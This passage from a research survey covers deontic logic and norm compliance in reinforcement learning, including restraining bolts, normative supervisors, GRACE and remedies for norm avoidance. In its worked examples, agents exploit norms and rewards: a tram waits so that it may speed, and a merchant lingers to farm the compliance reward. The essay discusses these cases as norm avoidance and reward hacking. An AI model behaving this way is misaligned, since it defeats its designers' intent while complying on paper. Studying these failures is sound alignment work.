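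Suppose λ is 0.4. From the start, the agent reaches state *s* with probability 0.5 and otherwise lands in a state from which it can never succeed. Its current action at *s* is certain to lead to success, so the probability of success from the start is 0.5 and the norm holds. Another action at *s* gives a higher reward but leads to success with a probability of only 0.5. The algorithm permits this action because 0.5 is above 0.4, and adopts it for the higher reward. The probability of success from the start drops to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the policy now breaks the norm. If the start offers only one action, no later step corrects this.

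The test can also be too strict, because a policy can satisfy the norm and still fall below the threshold at states along the way. In the six-state example, the norm requires the agent to reach the target with probability at least 0.3. The best policy does so with probability 0.5 from the start, but with probability 0 from three of the other states.

A simple repair would be for the algorithm to recalculate the success probability at the start before adopting an action, and to reject the action if the result is below λ. The proof would then hold, though each candidate action would need an extra calculation. The values of 71.05 and 26.03 remain valid because the final policies in those two runs do satisfy their norms.

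Even after the repair, the algorithm needs the transition probabilities of the MDP in advance, because it calculates success probabilities from them. An agent that learns by trial and error often doesn't have them.

### Where the obligation comes from

Makarova and Abbas use stit logic to explain why the constraint counts as an obligation, but they say that their theorem and its proof do not use it. In their version of the logic, expected act utilitarianism, an agent ought to bring about whatever holds when it acts optimally, and an action is optimal when no alternative has a higher expected utility. The mission reward cannot supply this utility, because the robot's only obligation would then be to finish its chores quickly. So there must be a second, implicit reward that measures how well the robot meets its obligations. The full two-level problem is to find, among the policies that are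 best by the implicit reward, the one that is best by the mission reward.

Nobody has written down the implicit reward, and it may be impossible to do so. Makarova and Abbas cite results about a related temporal logic, in which some requirements cannot be captured by any reward that depends only on the current step. They suspect that the same holds for their own logic. A designer could instead assign a utility to each complete history of the agent's world, but would then need a criterion for deciding which histories deserve the highest utility. Stating that criterion requires a logical formula of the kind the utility was meant to replace. Makarova and Abbas admit that this is circular, since the obligation then determines the utility that was supposed to explain it. They also note that it conflicts with a basic premise of stit logic, that obligations derive from utilities.

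The objection does not affect how the algorithm works, because the algorithm uses only the formula and the threshold. It does weaken the claim that the algorithm is specifically deontic, since the same procedure would enforce a limit on battery use. The formula also does not specify what an agent should do once it has failed, so contrary-to-duty obligations would need a further mechanism. Makarova and Abbas also leave conflicts between norms for later, and mention that Kasenberg and Scheutz had worked on these in 2018, outside DEON.

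### Exceptions that an agent can create

Defeasible rules cause a problem even when enforcement is perfect. An agent that maximises reward while complying literally with a norm will use any exception that increases its reward. In the rules for holiday cottages, the exception was a location by the sea, and an owner cannot easily move a cottage, but many exceptions are easier to arrange. Suppose a tram must keep to the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. It earns reward for each passenger, so it waits at the stop until more people have boarded, falls behind schedule, and then speeds.

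*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025), presented at DEON, compares several remedies for such behaviour on benchmark examples. The definitions and results below come from Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which covers the same subject. Alcaraz finds the problem in a version of the arcade game Pac-Man already used to test norm-following agents. The player must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so the player has a reason to walk up to the orange ones.

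Three terms matter here. An agent fails to comply when it does what the norm forbids, whether or not an exception applies. An exception defeats the norm, which means that the norm is not in force. A violation is a failure to comply with a norm that nothing has defeated. Alcaraz gives C the value −1 for non-compliance and D the value −1 for defeat, with 0 otherwise, and defines violation as V = min(0, C − D). For the tram this gives:

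| Tram | C | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| on time, within the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on time, speeding | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| late, within the limit | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| late, speeding | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The last row covers both a tram delayed by an accident and one that delayed itself on purpose. An agent that only minimises violations has no reason to avoid either.

Alcaraz separates the two by looking at how the exception arose and what else the agent could have done. He recognises two excuses for not complying with a defeated norm. The first applies when something external defeated the norm and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal. The second applies when the agent defeated the norm while pursuing some goal by compliant means, and could not have reached that goal compliantly without defeating the norm. Neither excuse covers the tram that waits in order to speed.

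As worded, the definition counts an agent as avoiding the norm unless both excuses hold. A car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road would therefore count as avoiding the norm, since its only excuse is an external cause. Alcaraz treats that car's choice as correct, so one excuse has to be enough.

People also avoid norms. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, dog adoptions rose, partly because owning a dog gave people a reason to go outside. Alcaraz argues that a law against this would probably stop sincere dog lovers too, and that people have a right to adopt a dog for any reason. In his view, artificial agents have no such rights, so designers can hold them to a stricter standard.

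His remedies all use a lexicographic order, in which no gain on a lower aim can make up for a loss on a higher one. The agent learns a separate estimate for each aim. It keeps the actions that do best on the top aim, then narrows these down by the next aim, and so on.

- Lex puts avoiding violations first, then complying with any norm that the agent itself defeated, and then reward.
- Lex-C inserts two aims before reward: reaching as many goals as possible, and then complying with norms generally, including those that something else defeated.
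- Lex-O has the same order as Lex-C, but it excuses a defeat that the agent caused on a compliant route to another goal.

An agent counts as responsible for a defeat if another available action would have made the defeat less likely. The agent has to remember that it is responsible, because the tram speeds some time after waiting. Unlike Lex, Lex-C and Lex-O also require the designer to specify which states count as goals.

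Alcaraz compared the remedies on six cases: two about a car facing a blocked road, two about an agent on an electricity grid, and two about the tram. In the simpler tram case, the tram should leave on time. In the other, the stop is so busy that serving it is a goal of its own, so the tram should wait, keep to the speed limit afterwards, and make up the time by shortening its next stop.

The policy that only maximises reward was right in one of the six cases, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. Lex went wrong where the blocked road had a detour. It allowed the car to use the pavement because the car had not caused the blockage, while Lex-C, which prefers compliant routes, chose the detour. Lex-C and Lex-O differed over an agent that may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. The agent draws less to leave some for its neighbours,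 and can then buy. Lex-C rules out the purchase because the agent caused the exception, but Lex-O allows it because helping the neighbours was itself one of the agent's goals.

These totals depend on answers that Alcaraz stipulated. He concedes in a footnote that readers may disagree about the neighbourly agent, and for those who do, Lex-C is right in all six cases and Lex-O in only five. The reward-maximising policy is also a weak baseline. In three of its five failures it simply violates the norm, for instance by speeding while on time, so much of its poor score has nothing to do with avoidance. An agent that minimises violations and then maximises reward would have been a better comparison.

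All six cases are tiny, and none involves chance. Alcaraz notes that the correct route may differ in an uncertain environment, because the agent may have to reduce its risk of ending up in a non-compliant state. He suggests allowing a small tolerance at each level of the ranking so the agent can accept some risk.

The definition of responsibility also applies to only one agent at a time. Two trams could therefore each hold up the other. Neither would have defeated its own norm, and both would be free to speed. Alcaraz leaves this kind of collaboration as an open problem.

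## Does logic suit learning systems, and how does DEON relate to AI alignment?

Jan Broersen, who hosted DEON 2018, also led REINS, a project at Utrecht University on responsible intelligent systems. Its members set out to develop logical methods for checking the responsibility of artificial agents, and later turned to the concept of responsibility itself. In the announcement of the project's closing conference, *Call for Participation Symposium on Responsible Intelligent Systems, Utrecht 11-13 February 2019*, Broersen (2018) wrote that the members believed their model-driven approach had a higher chance of success than any data-driven one, because responsibility is "too abstract and precarious a notion" for machines to learn from data. In a model-driven approach, people define responsibility formally, for instance in stit logic, and a program checks cases against the definition, whereas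 in a data-driven approach the program learns from examples.

Neither announcement develops the argument, and abstractness alone is a weak reason to prefer logic, since systems that learn from data pick up other abstract concepts. A better argument is that a system that learns only from behaviour cannot tell the careless engineer from the saboteur, but that is as much a reason for richer data as for logic. Both announcements also list the interplay between the two approaches as a direction for future work.

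Other arguments for logic are more practical. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) points out that an agent that learns ethics from human demonstrations needs many of them, and that nobody has proposed a way to verify that the people in them behaved ethically. If the agent then misbehaves, it is hard to tell from its policy what went wrong. Norms in a learned policy are also hard to change because the designer has to retrain the agent, whereas anyone can edit a list of rules.

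### What explicit rules require

One argument against using logic is that the rules are hard to write. Alcaraz notes that designers often have to write norms by hand, and that finding all the exceptions, and the exceptions to those, may be harder still. This restates the particularist's objection as an engineering problem. Alcaraz also says that logical methods often work poorly in large, uncertain or continuous environments, where the consequences of an action are unclear and every option may break some rule.

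Rules also need a link to perception. A program that receives an array of pixels can't apply a rule against eating ghosts unless it can identify which pixels show a ghost. Formally, it needs a labelling function, which assigns to each state the set of propositions that are true in it. Much of the work on norms in reinforcement learning assumes that the designer can supply one.

Researchers have tried to reduce the work of writing rules by hand by having algorithms learn them. Alcaraz's algorithm ARIA searches for a graph of arguments, some of which defeat others, that reproduces a set of past decisions. He tried it on 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare. The resulting graph agreed with 98.4% of the choices in the test set. In one case it favoured two people who were crossing legally over five who were crossing illegally.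 The explanation was that the two were crossing legally and that both groups had the same number of children.

Joris Graff described a similar step for his numeric logic at *Normative Reasons & AI*, a workshop in Saarbrücken in June 2026. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, can adjust the weights of reasons until they fit a set of moral decisions. This would explain where a weight such as 0.69 for a traffic violation comes from but would not justify it, since the method fits whatever decisions it is given. In both cases, learning removes some of the manual work but again relies on unverified human data, though people can read and correct the result.

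### Agreement on a hybrid

Deontic logicians met specialists in machine learning and law at two seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The centre's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* summarises the April 2018 seminar, whose participants included Natasha Alechina, Christoph Benzmüller, Matthias Scheutz and Leendert van der Torre. A working group discussed how to bring norms into machine learning. It proposed adding symbolic reasoning to learned systems because such reasoning is easier to regulate and to analyse for responsibility.

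Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues report in *Normative Reasoning for AI* that by April 2023 everyone in the working group on autonomous agents wanted to combine logic with learning. Logic can require a lot of computation and handles sensory data and chance poorly. Learning handles both well but lacks transparency, and it was unclear how it could deal with complex systems of norms. The group planned to translate norms into a form that a computer can process efficiently, such as answer set programming or a defeasible deontic logic, and then build the reasoning into the agent's training. They expected the integration with learning to be the hardest part.

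Another group at the seminar described a pattern in commercial AI. A company's system violates a norm, the company adds a constraint that makes this violation impossible, and the system then violates a different norm in a new situation. The group called this a "trap of update and adjust", which leads to behaviour that is neither desirable nor predictable. A system that represents norms as norms rather than as constraints might avoid this trap, since a norm can have exceptions and a more important norm can override it.

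### A theorem prover in the loop

A group at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, had already built a hybrid of this kind. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, attached a "normative supervisor" to an agent that had already learned its task. At each step it works as follows:

1. The supervisor translates the labels of the current state and the norms into a defeasible deontic logic.
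2. A theorem prover derives what is obligatory and forbidden. It also uses rules about what counts as what, since a norm may forbid violating privacy without mentioning that opening a certain file does so.
3. If the agent's preferred action would violate a norm, the supervisor replaces it with a compliant one.
4. If no action is compliant, the supervisor selects the lesser evil.

The supervisor also records violations and the conditions in which they occurred. Because the prover works while the agent is running, the norms can change without retraining. The logic can handle exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations, which the temporal logics common in safe reinforcement learning represent poorly.

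The agent plans without taking the norms into account, so it can reach a situation where every action breaks a rule and the supervisor can only limit the damage. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) therefore used the supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent. This version could not rank two non-compliant actions, so it failed on contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld later had the program count violations, and replaced the constant calls to the prover with a function built from the prover's conclusions.

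### Rewards that backfire

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan adapted a technique from safe reinforcement learning instead of using the prover. The technique is called the restraining bolt, after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The designer writes a requirement in temporal logic, and software converts it into an automaton that tracks what has happened so far. The agent observes the automaton's state along with its own and receives an extra reward, *r*, when the requirement is satisfied.

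This goes wrong with conditional norms, because "if *p*, then *q*" is satisfied whenever *p* is false. The agent then earns *r* at every step at which it is not breaking the norm, so it has a reason to make the run last longer. Neufeld and her co-authors give the example of a merchant who earns 50 points for collecting wood or ore and 100 for each item that reaches the market. A norm forbids taking wood, and bandits attack on the way. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the merchant has three policies to compare:

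- Obeying the norm is better than taking the wood only if *r* > 50 + 100γ⁶, which is about 103.1.
- Obeying and going to market is better than lingering among the bandits, which brings five more steps of reward, only if *r* is below about 60.0.

No value of *r* meets both conditions. Punishing violations without rewarding compliance solves this. The merchant then gets no reward for lingering, and any penalty above 103.1 makes obedience the best of the three policies.

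The idea comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 explained obligation in terms of violations and sanctions. An obligation to do *q* if *p* is expressed as a description of its violation, namely that at some point *p* holds and *q* does not. A contrary-to-duty obligation gets its own description and penalty, so the agent still has an incentive to meet it after breaking the original norm. The temporal logic has no operator for "ought", and deontic logic remains only in the designer's analysis of what counts as a violation.

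### A larger test

The earlier experiments with restraining bolts used environments small enough for the agent to store a value for every state and action. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler used neural networks instead in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, a paper for the 2026 conference on knowledge representation and reasoning (KR). They trained agents to play Pac-Man in a maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. Pac-Man can eat ghosts for a while after swallowing a power pellet, and each ghost eaten earns 200 points.

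The norms included a ban on eating ghosts, a duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, and a contrary-to-duty obligation to pause for one turn after eating one. The ban and the duty conflict, and the duty generally takes priority, so the ideal is to eat exactly one ghost per game. The researchers compared two standard algorithms: DQN, which learns the value of each action, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. They trained 20 policies for each entry and tested each policy in 10,000 games.

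| Norms | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games in which the duty was missed | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | DQN | 3.71 | 65% | 84% |
| none | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% |
| ban | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% |
| ban | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% |
| ban and duty | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% |
| ban and duty | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% |
| ban, duty and pause | DQN | 0.86 | 12% | 77% |
| ban, duty and pause | PPO | 1.10 | 3% | 90% |

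With PPO, the agent came close to the ideal of one ghost and failed to pause only about three times in a thousand games. DQN did badly on the conflict, partly because the researchers had tuned the penalties for PPO. Its results improved when they added a third norm and retuned the penalties, which suggests that success depends heavily on them. With only the ban in force, DQN's average score fell from about 1,490 to 869, mostly because ghosts are worth so many points.

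Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties by trying 100 combinations for each set of norms. An earlier method calculated them exactly but needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms in a small environment. They also gave up strict priorities like those in Alcaraz's remedies for norm avoidance. If avoiding collisions has absolute priority, a self-driving car never leaves the garage, because any journey carries some risk. Their measure lets a large improvement on a lower-priority norm make up for a slight loss on a higher-priority one. In Pac-Man, moving back towards strict priority slightly improved compliance with the higher-priority norm but caused many more violations of the lower-priority one.

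The agents in the table received 83 ready-made features, such as the positions of the ghosts. When agents learned from images, they still obeyed the simple ban, with about one violation in a thousand games. They did worse when the norms allowed them to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, because both turn pale when they become edible. Training failed for the combinations in which the ban and the duty conflict, including the contrary-to-duty obligation. Deontic logicians developed their special tools for these cases. Even when agents learned from images, the game still gave the automata correct labels. A program that had to recognise violations from the pixels would sometimes miss one or punish the agent wrongly.

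Between the 2022 supervisor and this test, the approach moved to neural networks and lost much of its explicit reasoning. An action blocked by the supervisor can be traced to the rule behind it, but the trained network's choices come with no such reason, and the evidence that it complies is a low average over many games. All of this work appeared outside DEON, although Neufeld also co-wrote the DEON 2025 paper on norm avoidance.

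### Norm avoidance and reward hacking

The merchant who lingers among the bandits is an example of reward hacking, a central problem in AI alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Alcaraz says reward hacking results from optimising an imperfect substitute for the true reward, so that the agent scores well on the substitute but badly on the true reward. He considers norm avoidance a separate problem, though the two may occur together. Unlike the merchant, the tram that waits so that it may speed creates an exception to a norm, and its reward for carrying passengers may be exactly what the operator wants.

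A written norm is arguably an imperfect stand-in for its purpose, which would make the two problems closely related, but they still differ in practice. A designer who suspects reward hacking usually has no formula for the true reward to compare with. A formal norm has explicit exceptions, so a program can record who caused an exception to apply. Alcaraz's remedies depend on this record, so they don't help when a rule defeats its purpose without any exception, as the reward for compliance did.

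### Norms in ordinary language

Language models raise the dispute between logic and learning in a new form, because they learn about ethics from text. Broersen discussed them in a talk at the 2023 Dagstuhl seminar, which Ciabattoni and colleagues summarise. He granted ChatGPT a weak form of ethical knowledge, since it can answer ethical questions, but argued that it cannot be using this knowledge as a basis for its own behaviour. Unlike the 2018 position, his argument allows that a system can learn something about ethics from data. He placed the failure in the connection between knowledge and action.

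Broersen also argued that the methods then used to give such systems ethical guardrails did little to repair this connection. Developers can try to repair it by training a model on norms written in ordinary language. Anthropic, for example, trains its language model Claude with a constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why.

Whether this answers Broersen depends on how far the training generalises. If it improves a model's conduct even in situations unlike those in the training, the disconnect is not complete. If it improves conduct only in familiar situations, the model may still answer an ethical question correctly and then act against that answer.

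Unlike formal norms, a constitution can be used without defining its terms in advance, and a model can apply it to situations its writers never considered, which partly answers the particularist's objection. But no prover can derive what the constitution requires in a given case, and good test results do not guarantee that the model will follow it elsewhere. With formal norms, the derivation is certain, but the rules and the labels may be wrong.

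### A moral module for a chatbot

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, try to combine the two. They object that training with a constitution leaves the moral reasoning inside an opaque network. Their architecture, GRACE, has a Moral Module that derives the permitted types of action, a Decision-Making Module that chooses a specific action, and a Guard that blocks the action if it does not fit a permitted type. The Decision-Making Module can be a language model. The Moral Module uses a version of John Horty's default logic, and a human or institutional adviser corrects the module by saying what the system should have done and why.

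Their example is a hypothetical therapy assistant that must protect private data and follow the patient's express wishes, with the wishes taking priority if the two conflict. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The location is private, so the assistant is not allowed to disclose it and does nothing. The adviser objects that it should have reported the danger. The Moral Module then adds a rule that foreseeable harm must be reported and ranks it above privacy.

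The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. Reporting the danger now conflicts with following the patient's wish, and no priority ranks one above the other. The Moral Module classifies both actions as permissible and passes the choice to the Decision-Making Module, which can estimate how serious the danger is. This is a weak point, because the hardest moral question in the example is left to the part of the system that pursues the assistant's goals. The adviser could add another priority, but only after seeing the problem.

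The rule about harm was also added after a failure, much as in the trap that the Dagstuhl group had described. (Kevin Baum, one of GRACE's designers, was a member of that group.) But GRACE adds a general reason that stronger reasons can override, so the correction also applies to other cases of foreseeable harm. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and leave the evaluation to later work. The example illustrates the design but does not show how often a real assistant would recognise a foreseeable harm.

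### Contacts and citations

Some deontic logicians now present their work as a contribution to AI alignment. Van Berkel's talk abstract *AI Alignment and Normative Reasoning* lists formal reasoning with norms and values as one of three areas where AI and ethics meet, alongside new ethical concerns and policy. He sees conflicts between norms as a key challenge, and notes a shift from showing that an obligation follows to explaining why it does. In overviews of machine ethics, Alcaraz calls deontic logic the usual basis of "top-down" approaches, which start from explicit norms, and Jahn and colleagues use three papers by Neufeld and her co-authors to represent the rule-based side.

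The two fields also had some personal contact at the June 2026 workshop *Normative Reasons & AI*. Graff, Alcaraz, van der Torre and two of GRACE's designers shared the programme with speakers on interpreting neural networks and on measuring the preferences of language models.

There is little evidence that alignment researchers cite DEON papers. GRACE cites deontic logicians such as Horty and Guido Governatori alongside alignment research, but nothing from the DEON proceedings. The KR paper cites nothing from them either, not even the norm avoidance paper that Neufeld co-wrote. Research on language models does draw on the general literature on deontic logic. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark, cites an encyclopedia article on the subject, and *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) cites the field's handbook. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), a study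 of how words like "must" affect models' judgements, cites work on normative multi-agent systems and research on the internal workings of language models.

There is also little evidence of citation in the other direction. Alcaraz discusses reward hacking in his thesis, and *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) cites later work on restraining bolts, but neither is a DEON paper. No title at DEON 2023 or 2025 mentions language models, though a paper on norms or reasons could still discuss them.
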